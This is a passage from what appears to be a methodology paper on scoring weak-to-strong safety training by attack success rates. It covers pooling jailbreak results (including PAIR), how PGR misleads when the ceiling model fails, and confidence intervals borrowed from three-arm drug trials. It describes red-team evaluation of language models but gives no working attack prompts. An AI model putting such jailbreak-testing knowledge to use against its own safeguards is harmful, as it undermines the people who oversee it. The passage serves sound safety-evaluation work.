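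Pooling the rates before dividing avoids this. The pooled score is an average of the individual PGRs, weighted by each attack's ceiling gap. Attack A accounts for 45 of the 52 points of total ceiling gap, so it gets 87% of the weight, while attack C gets 4%. Attacks that succeed about equally often against the weak supervisor and the ceiling have little influence, which is usually desirable. But a single attack can dominate the score. In this example, the pooled 0.60 mostly reflects attack A and hides the fact that attack B breaks all three models at nearly the same rate.

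The evaluator should pool the attacks' success rates, not their raw attempts. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, one attack family made 339 attempts per request and the other three made 3, 15 and 3. Pooling raw attempts would give the first family 94% of the weight only because it has more prompts. Fu and colleagues compare models' at-least-once rates only within a single attack, because the numbers of attempts differ so much.

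The third method takes the highest ASR for each model, even if different attacks produced them. This matches an attacker who knows which attack works best on the target. In the example, attack A succeeds most often against the weak supervisor and attack B against the student and the ceiling, which gives a PGR of 0.88. The score is high because attack B breaks the ceiling (35%) almost as often as the student (38%). Readers need to see these two rates next to the score to notice that both large models are still easy to break. Taking the maximum also favours rates that were high by luck, and more so as the number of attacks grows, so all three models have to be tested with the same attacks.

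The method of combining attack success rates can decide which of two models looks more robust. Of the two safety-trained versions of Qwen3-8B, the second had the lower mean ASR on three of the four attack families. The fourth, PAIR, was the worst attack for both models, succeeding on 8.6% of attempts against the first and 12.8% against the second. The first model therefore looks more robust under the worst-attack rule. Its average across the four families is also slightly lower, at 2.9% against 3.6%.

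The pooled score is the safest of the three to use as a single headline figure, with the attacks and their weights fixed beforehand and the worst-attack rates printed beside it. A stricter rule counts a request as broken if any attack on the list succeeds, but this adds the attacks' budgets together and pushes the rates for all three models towards 100%. It also requires a record of every attempt on every request. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of ASR are often ambiguous and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation. Other researchers can use a complete log of attempts to recompute the score under whichever rule they prefer.

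## Reading scores that are undefined, negative or above one

The PGR can be unusable even when the three attack success rates (ASRs) are measured carefully. Either the student's improvement over the weak supervisor or the ceiling's can be zero or negative. If only the student's improvement is negative, the PGR is negative, which means attacks break the student more often than its supervisor. If the ceiling's improvement is negative, the interpretation reverses, and a higher PGR means a less safe student.

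### All the orders in which the three rates can fall

Three rates can be ordered in thirteen ways, six without ties and seven with them. The table gives an example of each, using invented rates. A plus sign in the numerator column means that the student is safer than the weak supervisor, and a plus sign in the ceiling gap column means that the ceiling model is safer than the weak supervisor.

| Order, lowest ASR first | Weak, student, ceiling | Numerator | Ceiling gap | PGR | What happened |
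|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ceiling, student, weak | 40%, 25%, 10% | + | + | 0.5 (between 0 and 1) | Student safer than its supervisor, less safe than the ceiling |
| student, ceiling, weak | 40%, 5%, 10% | + | + | 1.17 (above 1) | Student safest of the three |
| ceiling, weak, student | 40%, 55%, 10% | − | + | −0.5 (negative) | Student least safe of the three |
| weak, student, ceiling | 20%, 30%, 40% | − | − | 0.5 (between 0 and 1) | Student less safe than its supervisor, ceiling least safe |
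| weak, ceiling, student | 20%, 50%, 40% | − | − | 1.5 (above 1) | Student least safe of the three |
| student, weak, ceiling | 20%, 10%, 40% | + | − | −0.5 (negative) | Student safest of the three |
| ceiling, then weak = student | 40%, 40%, 10% | 0 | + | 0 | Student no safer than its supervisor |
| weak = student, then ceiling | 20%, 20%, 40% | 0 | − | 0 | Student as safe as its supervisor, ceiling less safe |
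| student = ceiling, then weak | 40%, 10%, 10% | + | + | 1 | Student as safe as the ceiling, both safer than the supervisor |
| weak, then student = ceiling | 20%, 40%, 40% | − | − | 1 | Both large models less safe than the supervisor |
| student, then weak = ceiling | 20%, 10%, 20% | + | 0 | undefined | Student safest of the three |
| weak = ceiling, then student | 20%, 30%, 20% | − | 0 | undefined | Student least safe of the three |
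| all equal | 20%, 20%, 20% | 0 | 0 | undefined | No difference between the models |

When the supervisor, student and ceiling are ranked by attack resistance without ties, each range of PGR (negative, between 0 and 1, and above 1) occurs in two rankings, one with a positive ceiling gap and one with a negative gap. In these cases, you can't tell from the PGR alone whether the student is safer than its supervisor.

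Suppose the weak supervisor breaks on 20% of requests, the student on 50% and the ceiling on 40%. The student's improvement over the weak supervisor is −30 points and the ceiling's is −20, so the PGR is 1.5. The student is the least safe of the three models, breaking on two and a half times as many requests as the weak supervisor, yet the same score on an accuracy task would be a remarkable success. If the student instead breaks on only 10% of requests, it is the safest of the three, but its PGR is 10 / (−20), or −0.5, which looks like a failure.

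Most evaluators would probably notice a PGR of 1.5 or −0.5 and go back to the rates. Rates of 20%, 30% and 40% are more dangerous because they give a PGR of 0.5, which looks too ordinary to make anyone check further.

With a ceiling gap of 20 points, every point off the student's ASR adds 0.05 to the PGR, and with a gap of −20 points it subtracts 0.05. A team that tries several ways of labelling and keeps the one with the highest PGR would then keep the worst. Suppose three students have ASRs of 10%, 30% and 50%. If the supervisor is at 40% and the ceiling at 20%, they score 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. If the supervisor and the ceiling trade places, the scores are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. In general, exchanging the two turns a PGR into 1 minus that PGR:

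(ASR ceiling − ASR student) / (ASR ceiling − ASR weak) = 1 − PGR

The score is defensible even here, because PGR correctly measures how far the student has moved from its supervisor towards the ceiling, whether the ceiling is easier or harder to break than the supervisor. When the supervisor's ASR is 20% and the student's and ceiling's are both 40%, the PGR of 1 means that the student is exactly as easy to break as the same model trained on correct labels. The errors in the weak labels have not raised its ASR, so the evaluator should look for the cause in something the two large models share, such as their size, pretraining or training recipe. This is useful to know about the labels, but a reader who sees "performance gap recovered: 1" will mistake it for a finding about safety.

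### A sound ceiling and a student below its supervisor

A bad score can arise because the student got worse, because the ceiling failed, or because the gap is so small that noise determines the result. Each cause has a different remedy, so the evaluator has to know which one occurred.

In the image experiment by Jeon and colleagues, the student fell below its supervisor on 11 of 19 corruption types, and the student's poor performance clearly caused these negative scores. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on clean images, while the student and the ceiling both used the much stronger DINO ResNet50. The ceiling beat the supervisor by at least 12 percentage points on every corruption type, so neither a failed ceiling nor noise in the denominator can explain the negative scores.

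The students did not fall far below their supervisors, though. Jeon and colleagues ran the test in two set-ups, one with AlexNet as released and one in which they retrained its final layer from five random starting points. The worst result in the retrained set-up was for images blurred as if through glass, of which the supervisor classified 9.56% correctly, the student 7.82% and the ceiling 31.80%, for a PGR of −0.08. On 17 of the 19 types the PGR lay between −0.08 and 0.01, so it is more accurate to say that the student learned almost nothing beyond its supervisor than that it got worse.

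The count of 11 is also less certain than it looks. It counts the types on which the average of the two PGRs is negative. The student fell below its supervisor on 6 types with the released AlexNet and on 14 with the retrained one, but one of those 14 seems to be a mistake. For fog, the published table lists a PGR of −2.75%, even though the student's accuracy (14.04%) is slightly higher than the supervisor's (13.92%). If the accuracies are right, the average PGR for fog becomes positive and the count drops to 10. Readers can spot this discrepancy only because the table includes the accuracies as well as the PGR.

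Since the ceiling was sound, the researchers could try to improve the supervision. Their method, RAVEN, trains the student on the predictions of several weak models and learns during training how much weight to give each one. It begins with the examples on which all the weak models agree. With RAVEN, the student fell below its supervisor on only 2 of the 19 types, but the PGR exceeded 0.06 on only two others (altered colour saturation and altered brightness).

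PGR can fall even when the student improves. When Pawelczyk and colleagues trained only the weak supervisor against adversarially altered inputs, the student's accuracy on such inputs rose, but it lost its lead because the supervisor's accuracy, which sets the zero point of the scale, rose more. Suppose better safety training lowers the supervisor's attack success rate from 40% to 20% and the student's from 25% to 22%, while the ceiling stays at 10%. The PGR falls from 0.5 to −0.2 even though the student is safer than before. Comparisons of PGR across different supervisors therefore also need the student's own attack success rate.

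### When the ceiling fails

Pawelczyk and colleagues did not calculate PGR. They count a property as passing from a weak model to a strong one only if the student is more trustworthy than its weak supervisor and the ceiling is more trustworthy than the student. For attack resistance, this means the ceiling must have the lowest attack success rate and the weak model the highest. They applied this test to four properties under three training schemes.

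| Models trained for the property | Fairness | Robustness to changes in writing style | Robustness to adversarially altered inputs | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | fails | passes | passes | fails |
| Weak supervisor only | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| Weak supervisor and student | passes | passes | passes | fails |

Six of the twelve combinations fail, but PGR could still be computed for each of them unless the ceiling and the supervisor scored exactly the same.

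Model size also matters. When both models were trained against altered inputs, the expected order held for a supervisor of 14 million parameters, even when the student had 6.9 billion. It did not hold for a supervisor of 70 million parameters, whether the student had 410 million or a billion. The researchers suggest that a strong model may become robust without its supervisor's help, or that the size difference affects what carries over. The larger supervisor was also generally more robust after its own training, which left the student less room to improve on it and may partly explain the result.

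Privacy fails under all three schemes. The researchers fine-tuned the models on emails from a sample of 10,000 in the Enron corpus, a public archive of company correspondence. To protect a model, they trained it with a method that limits the influence of any single email. Without this protection, the attack extracted 18% from the supervisor and 45% from the student. Protecting only the supervisor lowered these rates to 14% and 44%, which barely helped the student.

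The paper plots the ceiling model's extraction rate but gives no number for it in the text, describing it only as no better than the weak model's. The version Pawelczyk and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2026 still reports no sign that privacy carries over.

Both students leak more than the protected supervisor. If the ceiling did too, the numerator and the gap would both be negative, and the PGR would be positive. The ceiling's actual rate is missing, but with an invented rate of 30%, the student without protection would score (14 − 44) / (14 − 30), or 1.88, and the protected student, at 26%, would score (14 − 26) / (14 − 30), or 0.75. The protection removed 18 points of leakage, yet the PGR would fall by more than half. The protected student's 0.75 would still look like a good score, although that student leaks nearly twice as much as its supervisor.

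The extraction rates also aren't fully comparable, because Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the supervisor and the ceiling on the emails those two models had trained on, but tested the student on a separate set that the supervisor had labelled. The numerator, unlike the ceiling gap, therefore compares rates measured on different emails. The choice of emails probably doesn't explain a difference as large as 14% against 44%, but a careful evaluator would test all three models on the same text, or at least check that both sets are equally easy to extract.

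### Gaps too small to divide by

When the ceiling is only slightly better than the supervisor, small differences in accuracy become large differences in PGR, as in the text experiments by Jeon and colleagues. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the supervisor scored 25.7% and a seven-billion-parameter ceiling scored 27.6%. Eight ways of training the student gave accuracies from 24.7% to 26.5%, a spread of 1.8 points, but PGRs from −0.53 to 0.43. Two of the methods have the same printed accuracy as the supervisor, 25.7%, but their PGRs are 0.016 and −0.026, with opposite signs because of digits that rounding removed.

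When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small, PGR can also rank a smaller loss as worse than a larger one. One of the eight methods combines several weak models by estimating how uncertain their labels are. On a set of product reviews, its student scored 3.45 points below the supervisor, and the ceiling was only 1.59 points above the supervisor, so the PGR was −2.18. With another pair of models on a shifted version of the task, the student scored 7.27 points below the supervisor, but the PGR was only −0.78 because the gap was 9.32 points.

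If the supervisor, student and ceiling are equally robust, their measured rates differ only by chance. Ignoring ties, all six orderings of the rates are then equally likely, so about a third of experiments should give a negative PGR, a third a PGR above 1, and a third a PGR between 0 and 1. The scores also centre on 0.5, because swapping the supervisor and the ceiling turns a PGR of x into 1 − x, and both arrangements are equally likely. The typical score when the models are equally robust is therefore about the same as when the student has recovered half the gap.

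Such differences are common at the usual sample sizes. If two models both have a true ASR of 30% and an evaluator tests each on 200 requests with independent outcomes, their measured rates will differ by 5 percentage points or more in over a quarter of comparisons. An evaluator needs a confidence interval on the gap before interpreting the ratio.

### What the usual repairs hide

To avoid scores that are undefined, negative or above one, evaluators can clip the score to the range from 0 to 1, drop cases without a positive ceiling gap, put a floor under the denominator, or report a difference instead of a ratio. The next table applies each of these repairs to the same invented rates. The floor replaces any ceiling gap below 5 points, including a negative one, with 5 points.

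| Weak, student, ceiling | Raw PGR | Clipped | Non-positive gaps dropped | Floor of 5 points | Weak minus student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 25%, 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 points |
| 40%, 55%, 10% | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −15 points |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 | dropped | −2 | −10 points |
| 20%, 50%, 40% | 1.5 | 1 | dropped | −6 | −30 points |
| 20%, 10%, 40% | −0.5 | 0 | dropped | 2 | 10 points |
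| 30%, 27%, 28% | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 3 points |

Clipping scores to the range from zero to one is the worst of these options. It gives a perfect score to the student that breaks on 50% of requests and a zero to the one that breaks on 10%, and it leaves the misleading score of 0.5 unchanged. Even when the ceiling model is sound, clipping gives a zero both to a student that learned nothing and to one that became easier to attack, and these are the two cases a safety evaluator most needs to tell apart.

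Clipping also biases averages upwards, because it removes negative noise and keeps positive noise. For example, in the corruption results with the retrained AlexNet, the average PGR of ordinary weak-to-strong training over the 19 corruption types is about −0.2%. Clipping each score before averaging would raise it to 2.0%.

Clipping scores above one down to one can hide a real success. *Trust Functions* reports that its students sometimes beat their ceiling, in part because the filtered weak labels were often optimal where the ground-truth labels were not. A student can also resist more attacks than its ceiling, but sometimes only because it refuses more requests overall, including harmless ones.

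On accuracy tasks, researchers can often drop the cases without a positive ceiling gap, because a dataset on which correct labels don't help is no use for measuring how well weak labels work. In a safety evaluation, however, the failure of correct labels is one of the more important findings. If an evaluator runs five attacks, drops three because the ceiling was no safer than the weak supervisor, and reports an average PGR of 0.8, that average covers only the two attacks that ordinary safety training can handle.

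Dropping cases without a positive gap doesn't protect against noise either. When the models are equally robust, half of all experiments show a positive gap by chance, usually because the weak supervisor's measured ASR was too high, the ceiling's was too low, or both. The supervisor's ASR is also in the score's numerator, so overestimating it makes the student look improved. The remaining scores still centre on about 0.5. An evaluator who drops cases should at least report how many were dropped and the three ASRs for each.

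A floor under the denominator prevents a gap of 1 or 2 points from producing an enormous score. The version used in the table also restores the right sign when the ceiling has failed, because it keeps the denominator positive. But the size of the score then depends on the floor. The student at 50% scores −6 with a floor of 5 points and −3 with a floor of 10, and neither score can be read as a share of the gap recovered. The floor also penalises students when the gap is small but real. If the true gap is 2 points and the floor is 5, a student that fully matches its ceiling scores 0.4, which looks like a partial failure. Some evaluators might prefer to apply the floor to the absolute size of the gap and keep its sign, but this leaves every reversed score reversed.

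Plain differences have the fewest problems. The weak supervisor's ASR minus the student's is always defined, and it is positive exactly when the student is safer. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) faces a similar choice when comparing how strong a trading strategy looks on the data used to select it with how strong it looks on later data. A ratio of the two becomes unstable when the later result is close to zero, so the paper relies mainly on the difference and uses a stabilised ratio only as an extra aid for ranking results within one study.

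The difference between the supervisor's ASR and the student's doesn't show how large an improvement is in relative terms. A 10-point improvement could be a drop from 90% to 80% or from 12% to 2%, and it could be all that correct labels would have achieved or a small part of it. PGR measures that share, which is lost if only the difference is reported. Adding a second difference, the student's ASR minus the ceiling's, recovers most of the missing information. If the ASR is 20% for the supervisor, 50% for the student and 40% for the ceiling, the two differences show that the student is 30 points less safe than its supervisor and 10 points less safe than the ceiling, which is clearly a bad result.

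It is probably best to report all three rates in every case and to calculate PGR only where the ceiling gap is clearly positive. Elsewhere, the entry can read, for example, "no PGR, ceiling gap −20 points", followed by the two differences. When the gap is clearly positive, negative scores and scores above 1 should be reported unchanged.

### Equal rates, different failures

When the ceiling gap is positive, a PGR of exactly 1 means that the student and the ceiling have the same ASR, but they may still fail on different requests.

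Suppose an evaluator sends 200 harmful requests to each model, and the attack succeeds 80 times against the weak supervisor, 20 times against the student and 20 times against the ceiling. The PGR is 1 in every row of this table.

| Relation between the failures | Both break | Only the student breaks | Only the ceiling breaks | Neither breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 20 | 0 | 0 | 180 |
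| Unrelated | 2 | 18 | 18 | 162 |
| No overlap | 0 | 20 | 20 | 160 |

*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in research on contaminated benchmarks, where researchers try to return a model that has memorised test questions to the performance of a clean model. The usual measure compares the two models' average scores. If the repaired model scores too high on half of the questions and too low by the same amount on the other half, the averages match even though the repair failed on every question.

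Their alternative is to sample many answers to each question, estimate the probability of a correct one, and compare the two models question by question. Applied to attacks, it would be

average over all requests of |p student − p ceiling|

where p is the chance that an attempt on that request succeeds. The bars mean that the sign is ignored, so opposite errors add up instead of cancelling. The result is zero only if the two models match on every request, and it can never be smaller than the difference between their average success rates.

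Hou and colleagues also point out a weakness of this measure: if the reference model gives the same answer to most questions, a trivial model can match it on most of them. Suppose a ceiling always breaks on 10% of requests and never on the rest. A student that refuses everything differs from it by only 0.10 on average. Hou and colleagues address this by grouping the questions according to the reference model's probability, averaging within each group, and weighting the groups equally. In the example, the difference is 0 in one group and 1 in the other, so the result rises to 0.5. The student is safer than the ceiling, but the measure doesn't show this because it captures only how similar the two models are.

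Noise is a bigger problem here than when comparing averages, because absolute differences never cancel out. With 50 attempts per request and a true 10% chance of success on each attempt, the success rates from two runs of the same attack on the same model would differ by about 0.05 on average. The evaluator should attack the ceiling model twice and use the difference between the runs as the baseline. If the budget allows, a second ceiling model trained on the same correct labels from a different random start makes a better baseline, because models trained the same way can also break on different jailbreaks.

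A PGR of 1 is enough to support the claim that weak labels gave as much overall resistance as correct ones. A developer who has studied the ceiling's failures and wants to rely on that knowledge when deploying the student also needs to know whether the two models fail on the same requests. If their failures are unrelated, a filter that blocks the 20 requests known to break the ceiling would stop 2 of the student's failures and miss the other 18.

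## Putting an interval on the score and testing it

A PGR divides one difference between attack success rates (ASRs) by another, and both differences contain sampling error. Suppose an attack succeeds against the weak supervisor on 80% of 200 requests, against the student on 75% and against the ceiling on 70%. These rates are invented, as are all the model results below. The PGR is 0.5, and the standard error of the ceiling gap is

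√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.043

or 4.3 points. Another sample of 200 requests could easily give a gap of 4 or 16 points instead of 10. If the student's improvement stayed at 5 points, the PGR would be 1.25 with the smaller gap and 0.31 with the larger one.

The problem is that the denominator might be zero. Franz explains in *Ratios* (2007) that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has no expected value and no variance. If the numerator and denominator are independent normal variables with mean zero, the ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the average of many draws is no more precise than a single draw.

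PGR behaves much the same way when the three models are equally robust, except that the scores centre on 0.5 instead of 0. Half of all scores fall outside the range from −0.37 to 1.37. If none of twenty independent attacks separates the models, the average of their PGRs is about as erratic as the PGR from one attack.

### The same ratio in drug trials

Medical statisticians have studied this ratio for more than two decades. In a three-arm trial, some patients receive a placebo, some an established reference drug and some a new drug. Lee, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Conducting the non-inferiority test for the means with unknown coefficient of variation*, describe the usual measure of success as

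(effect of new drug − effect of placebo) / (effect of reference − effect of placebo)

This is the fraction of the reference drug's effect that the new drug retains. A developer might want to show that the fraction is at least 0.8. The formula becomes PGR if we replace the placebo with the weak supervisor, the reference drug with the ceiling and the new drug with the student. Unlike a drug's effect, ASR is better when it is lower, but this change of sign cancels in the ratio.

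The trial can show how much of the reference drug's effect the new drug retains only if the reference worked. This requires *assay sensitivity*, the term in US FDA guidance for a trial's ability to tell effective treatments from weaker or useless ones. Without it, similar results for the two drugs prove little, because the drugs would also perform alike if neither had any effect.

This is a practical problem for conditions such as depression, where an established drug's effect varies a lot between trials. *Simultaneous confidence intervals for an extended Koch-Röhmel design in three-arm non-inferiority trials* (Scharpenberg and Brannath, 2023) calls it "both easy and worthless" to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established drug that has failed. An evaluator has the same problem when the ceiling model breaks as often as the weak supervisor, because a student that matches this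 ceiling has matched a model on which correct labels had no visible effect.

Hida and Tango turned the requirement into a condition on all three arms in *On the three-arm non-inferiority trial including a placebo with a prespecified margin* (2011). The margin, Δ, is the largest shortfall from the reference that one is willing to ignore. The new drug must come within Δ of the reference, and the reference must beat the placebo by more than Δ. For attack success rates, the condition is

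ASR student < ASR ceiling + Δ < ASR weak

Suppose the ceiling's ASR is 70%, the weak supervisor's is 73%, and the margin is 5 points. A student at 74% is within the margin of the ceiling but is easier to break than its supervisor. The right-hand inequality rules this case out.

The margin can also be a fraction of the gap. Tang, Yu and Tang (2014), in *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials*, treat yes-or-no outcomes this way and mention one half and one third as common fractions. The student then has to recover at least one half or two thirds of the gap, and the ceiling only has to beat the weak supervisor by more than zero. This matches a claim about PGR, but with enough data, a ceiling only a tenth of a point better than the weak supervisor would pass. A safety evaluator should probably also set a minimum gap in points, below which the share recovered doesn't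 matter in practice.

Scharpenberg and Brannath describe a fallback for trials in which the reference drug turns out to be weak. The new drug must then beat the placebo by a fixed amount based on the reference's effect in earlier trials. Attack evaluations have no such history, so an evaluator would have to choose the amount in advance, for example "the student's ASR is at least 10 points below its supervisor's". The evaluator can then still report a tested result when the ceiling fails, although it isn't a PGR.

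The analogy has limits. Each patient receives only one treatment, but all three models can face the same requests, which usually makes the comparison more precise. A placebo also doesn't affect the new drug, whereas the weak supervisor writes the student's labels, so retraining the supervisor changes the student too. The most serious difference is that 200 patients test a drug 200 times, while 200 requests sent to one model test a single outcome of its training. If the evaluator retrains the student from another random start, the student's ASR may differ by several points.

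### Testing a claim without dividing

An evaluator often wants to support a claim such as "the student recovered at least a quarter of the gap". Write t for the claimed fraction. If the ceiling gap is positive, one can multiply both sides of PGR > t by the gap and rearrange:

(1 − t) × ASR weak + t × ASR ceiling − ASR student > 0

The first two terms give the ASR of an imaginary student that recovered exactly the fraction t. The test is whether the real student's ASR is lower. Nothing is divided, so a small gap cannot make the result explode. When the three rates come from independent samples, the standard error of the left-hand side is

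√[(1 − t)² × V weak + t² × V ceiling + V student]

where each V is the variance of a measured rate, ASR × (1 − ASR) / n for n requests.

In this example, the weak model, the student and the ceiling have ASRs of 40%, 25% and 10%, each measured on 200 requests. For t = 0.2, the imaginary student's ASR is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34%, and the real student's is 9 points lower. The standard error is 4.15 points, so the difference is 2.17 standard errors above zero and passes the usual threshold of 1.96. For t = 0.25, the difference is only 1.85 standard errors above zero and fails. The data support the claim that the student recovered at least a fifth of the gap, but not that it recovered at least a quarter, even though the PGR is 0.5.

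With the rates of 80%, 75% and 70%, the test fails even at t = 0. The student's ASR is 5 points below its supervisor's, and the standard error of that difference is 4.2 points. The difference is therefore only 1.2 standard errors, so these data don't show that the student improved at all.

The test is only valid together with a test of the ceiling gap. If the ceiling is easier to break than the weak supervisor, multiplying by the gap reverses the inequality, and bad students can pass. Suppose the true ASRs are 20% for the weak supervisor, 25% for the student and 40% for the ceiling. For t = 0.5, the imaginary student's ASR is 30%, so the real student passes by 5 points although it is less safe than its supervisor. The evaluator should test the gap first and make the claim about recovery only if the gap is clearly positive. Each test can use the full significance level, because the evaluator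 makes the claim only if both succeed.

The normal approximation behind these standard errors is good enough for a few hundred requests and middling rates, but worse for small samples or rates close to 0 or 100%. Tang and colleagues simulated trials with 30 or 60 patients in total and a nominal false-claim rate of 5%. The plain test had a median false-claim rate of 6.5%. A score test, which calculates the standard error from rates that satisfy the null hypothesis exactly, had a median of 5.0%. Also replacing the normal distribution with a bootstrap (repeated simulation from those rates) kept the false-claim rate between 4.5% and 5.5% in 84% of the simulated settings, compared with 7% for the plain test. An evaluator whose ceiling breaks on only two or three requests should use one of these corrections.

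Their example with real data shows why the gap between the reference and placebo matters. Adverse events occurred in 7 of 61 patients on placebo, 10 of 59 on the reference drug and 12 of 58 on the new one. (A high rate is bad here, but the arithmetic is the same.) The ratio is 1.68, which looks as if the new drug easily outdid the reference. But the reference differed from placebo by only 5.5 points, less than one standard error. None of the fifteen combinations of test and calculation method gave evidence that the ratio exceeded 0.6, with p-values from 0.14 to 0.52. Tang and colleagues test only the retained fraction and assume that the reference has already beaten placebo, which these counts would not have shown.

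### Fieller's interval

An interval for PGR contains every value of t that the test does not reject. Fieller showed how to find such intervals for ratios in general in papers published between 1932 and 1954. N is the student's improvement, D is the ceiling gap, V_N and V_D are their variances, and C is their covariance. When the samples are independent, C is the variance of the weak supervisor's ASR, because that is the only rate N and D share.

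If the true PGR is ρ, then N − ρD has an expected value of zero and a variance of V_N − 2ρC + ρ²V_D. The 95% interval consists of all values of ρ for which N − ρD lies within z = 1.96 standard errors of zero:

(N − ρD)² ≤ z² × (V_N − 2ρC + ρ²V_D)

Collecting the powers of ρ gives a quadratic inequality, Aρ² − 2Bρ + K ≤ 0, with

A = D² − z²V_D
B = ND − z²C
K = N² − z²V_N

If A is positive, the ends of the interval are (B ± √(B² − AK)) / A.

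For the rates of 80%, 75% and 70%, N is 0.05, D is 0.10, V_N is 0.00174, V_D is 0.00185 and C is 0.0008. This gives A = 0.00289, B = 0.00193 and K = −0.00417, and the interval runs from −0.71 to 2.04. Given these data, the student could be clearly less safe than its supervisor, much safer than the ceiling, or anywhere in between, so reporting "PGR 0.5" without the interval would be seriously misleading.

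A is positive only if the gap is more than 1.96 times its standard error. Here it is 2.3 times, so the interval is finite but wide. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) shows geometrically why the interval is otherwise unbounded. The ceiling gap is plotted on the horizontal axis and the student's improvement on the vertical one, with an ellipse around the measured point to represent the uncertainty. The PGR is the slope of the line from the origin to that point, and Fieller's interval contains the slopes of all lines through the origin that intersect the ellipse. As the ellipse approaches the vertical axis, where the gap is zero, some of these lines become almost vertical and their slopes grow without limit.

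If the ellipse crosses the vertical axis but does not contain the origin, the interval splits into two infinite pieces. Suppose the weak supervisor, student and ceiling break on 80%, 60% and 75% of 200 requests each. The PGR is 4, and Fieller's method excludes only the values between −4.9 and 1.6. The student is clearly the safest of the three, but the data don't settle whether the ceiling is safer than the supervisor. If it is, the student has recovered at least 1.6 times the gap. If the ceiling is less safe, the denominator is negative and the PGR is below −4.9.

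If the ellipse contains the origin, the method gives an interval from minus to plus infinity. This happens with only 100 requests per model and rates of 80%, 75% and 70%. Von Luxburg and Franz suspect that practitioners avoid Fieller's method because such intervals look strange. But other statisticians have proved that any method that always gives finite limits for a ratio can miss the true value far more often than its stated confidence level allows.

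The most common of these methods is the *delta method*, which replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation. Its standard error for PGR is

√(V_N − 2ρC + ρ²V_D) / D

with the measured PGR in place of ρ. In the example this is 0.37, which gives an interval from −0.23 to 1.23, only about half as wide as Fieller's. An even simpler shortcut treats the weak supervisor's and the ceiling's rates as known and counts only the student's sampling error, for an interval from −0.10 to 1.10. Such an error bar can help in comparing students that share a supervisor and a ceiling, but it greatly understates the uncertainty of the PGR itself.

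Franz found a more extreme case in published biological data, where the denominator was barely distinguishable from zero. Fieller's upper limit was 498, while every other method gave a limit below 10. Throughout his simulations, Fieller's intervals contained the true ratio close to 95% of the time. The delta method and ordinary bootstraps did so only when the denominator was well away from zero, and he recommends them only when it is more than three standard errors away. Since Fieller's formula takes a few lines of code and agrees closely with the delta method when the gap is large, it seems best to use Fieller's every time.

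### How many requests are enough

The next table keeps the rates at 80%, 75% and 70% and changes only the number of requests, again with independent samples.

| Requests per model | Ceiling gap in standard errors | 95% Fieller interval for a PGR of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | excludes nothing |
| 200 | 2.3 | −0.71 to 2.04 |
| 500 | 3.7 | −0.02 to 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 0.16 to 0.87 |
| 2,000 | 7.4 | 0.26 to 0.75 |
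| 5,000 | 11.6 | 0.35 to 0.65 |

With a ten-point gap, the interval only becomes informative at around 1,000 requests, where it excludes both no recovery and full recovery. At 2,000 requests, it still ranges from a quarter to three quarters of the gap recovered. Feng and colleagues and Fu and colleagues each tested 159 harmful requests, which is too few for an informative PGR when the gap is this small.

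Widening the gap narrows the interval far more than adding requests does. Rates of 40%, 25% and 10% also give a PGR of 0.5, but with 200 requests per model the interval runs from 0.23 to 0.73, about as narrow as with 2,000 requests for the ten-point gap. As a rule of thumb, halving the gap requires four times as many requests for the same precision. Sample sizes in drug trials follow a similar pattern. In one of the designs Scharpenberg and Brannath compare, halving the margin raised the optimal number of patients from 801 to 2,815.

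Evaluators can choose a sample size to suit the claim they want to test. Suppose a student's true PGR is 0.5, and they want an 80% chance of showing that it recovered at least a quarter of the gap. They need about 460 requests per model if the three models' rates are 40%, 25% and 10%, and about 3,650 if the rates are 80%, 75% and 70%.

The requests need not be divided equally. In the test formula, the student's rate has a weight of 1 and the other two rates share a weight of 1, so the student's sampling error matters most. For t = 0.5 and the rates of 80%, 75% and 70%, the test is most precise when the student gets about half of all attempts. Hida and Tango derive the optimal division for their own condition, and Osaka University's *Sample Size Calculation for HT design (Three-arm non-inferiority trial)* provides R code for it. But with an unequal division, some requests go only to the student,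 which loses the advantage of shared requests.

Adding attempts per request reduces the standard error less than adding requests does. Suppose an attempt succeeds 50% of the time on half of the requests and 10% of the time on the other half, for a mean ASR of 30%. With one attempt at each of 200 requests, the standard error of the mean ASR is 3.2 points. Ten attempts per request reduce it to 1.7 points, but 50 attempts only reduce it to 1.5, because the remaining error comes from which requests were sampled. Treating the 2,000 attempts in the ten-attempt case as independent would give a standard error of 1.0 point, which is too small.

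### Using the same requests on all three models

When all three models face the same requests, some requests tend to break every model and others rarely break any. Subtracting one model's rate from another's cancels this shared difficulty. To use this, the evaluator codes each outcome as 1 if the request broke the model and 0 if it did not. For each request, the evaluator then subtracts the student's outcome from the weak supervisor's, and separately subtracts the ceiling's outcome from the weak supervisor's. The averages of these two differences are N and D. Their variances and covariance across requests, divided by the number of requests, replace the earlier values of V_N, V_D and C.

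Here is a possible set of outcomes for the 200 requests. Each model's total matches the earlier rates of 80%, 75% and 70%.

| Models that break on the request | Requests |
|---|---|
| All three | 120 |
| Weak supervisor and student | 15 |
| Weak supervisor and ceiling | 10 |
| Student and ceiling | 5 |
| Weak supervisor only | 15 |
| Student only | 10 |
| Ceiling only | 5 |
| None | 20 |

The weak supervisor and the ceiling have different outcomes on only 40 requests. The weak supervisor breaks on 30 of these and the ceiling on 10, so the gap is still 20 requests, or 10 points. The gap's standard error falls from 4.3 points to 3.1, and Fieller's interval narrows from [−0.71, 2.04] to about [−0.2, 1.2]. Sharing the requests improves precision here roughly as much as doubling their number would.

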